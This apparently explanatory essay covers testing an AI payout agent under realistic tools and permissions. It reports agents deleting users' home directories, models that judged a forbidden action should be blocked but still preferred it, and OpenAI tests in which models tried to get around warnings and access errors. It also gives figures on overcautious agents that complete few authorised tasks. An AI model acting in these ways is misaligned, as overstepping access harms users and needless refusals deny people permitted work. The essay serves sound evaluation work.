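Agents can also fail in ordinary use under conditions that a test leaves out. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files in a handful of cases. The users had given it full access to their computers without a sandbox, and a mistake with a directory setting wiped the entire home directory. OpenAI called this an honest mistake and promised more safeguards. A confirmation policy may not prevent such an error, because a model that misidentifies the home directory as a temporary folder may not ask before clearing it.

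### Testing a particular agent

A company should test its agent with the tools, instructions and permissions it will use at work, since the same model can behave very differently with a different search tool. For the payout agent, it could build a copy of the payment system that sends no real money and prepare tasks in pairs. In one pair, the supplier's record specifies the Ethereum blockchain in one version and leaves the chain blank in the other. In another pair, the record system contains either one or two suppliers with the right name. When there are two, the company could vary whether the search lists both, counts them or shows only the first.

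The company should score the agent from the payment log, and use its messages only to check whether it explained itself. A correct statement about risk is weak evidence of what an agent will do. In *SAYS BLOCK, STILL ACTS*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models a choice of actions that included a forbidden one. The models sometimes judged that the forbidden action should be blocked but still preferred it when choosing an action.

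Chen and colleagues also changed the models' internal activity directly. A change that strongly pushed the judgement towards "block" affected the choice of action at most 4 per cent as much as a change aimed at the action itself. They measured preferences among possible tool calls, not complete runs, and larger models may differ. Still, the result is a good reason not to test an agent by asking whether it would make a payment.

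A score should also count needless checks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian gave agents 120 tasks that lacked information or permission and 24 authorised tasks, in which the user had supplied what was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped 61.7 per cent of the unsafe actions but completed only 29.2 per cent of the authorised tasks. When told to be careful, GPT-4o stopped more unsafe actions but completed only 4.2 per cent of the authorised tasks, down from 79.2 per cent. These completion rates are rough because there were only 24 authorised tasks, but the fall is too large to dismiss.

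How cautious an agent should be depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose 20 of an agent's next 1,000 payments are wrong. A cautious agent stops 95 per cent of the wrong payments and needlessly interrupts 40 per cent of the correct ones, while a bolder agent stops 85 per cent and interrupts 5 per cent. If each needless interruption costs $20 and each wrong payment that goes through costs $10,000, the cautious agent's mistakes cost $17,840 and the bolder agent's cost $30,980. If a wrong payment costs only $1,000, the totals are $8,840 and $3,980. The company can also change the price of a test within the same task to see whether the agent checks less often when checks cost more.

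Finally, the company should check whether a failed probe changes what the agent does. It can let the agent send its test transfer and then vary the reply across runs, so that the supplier returns the money, says it hasn't received it, or doesn't answer the question. If the agent pays in 95 per cent of runs after a success and 90 per cent after a failure, the test result barely affects its decision.

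Testing first loses much of its value if the agent ignores even an occasional failed test. In the earlier example with a 2 per cent chance of a wrong address, testing first was worth about $365. That value falls to about $176 if the agent pays anyway after one in ten failed tests, and to zero if it does so after about one in five.

The company should also watch what the agent does after the failure, because the agent may look for a way around the obstacle. In OpenAI's tests of how models respond to warnings and access errors, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 per cent. Most of those situations had low stakes, and OpenAI ran the tests without its usual safeguards. Similarly, the payout agent might respond to a missing test transfer by paying through another blockchain that nobody has tested. The company should log that as a failure even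 if the agent never sends money to the original address.
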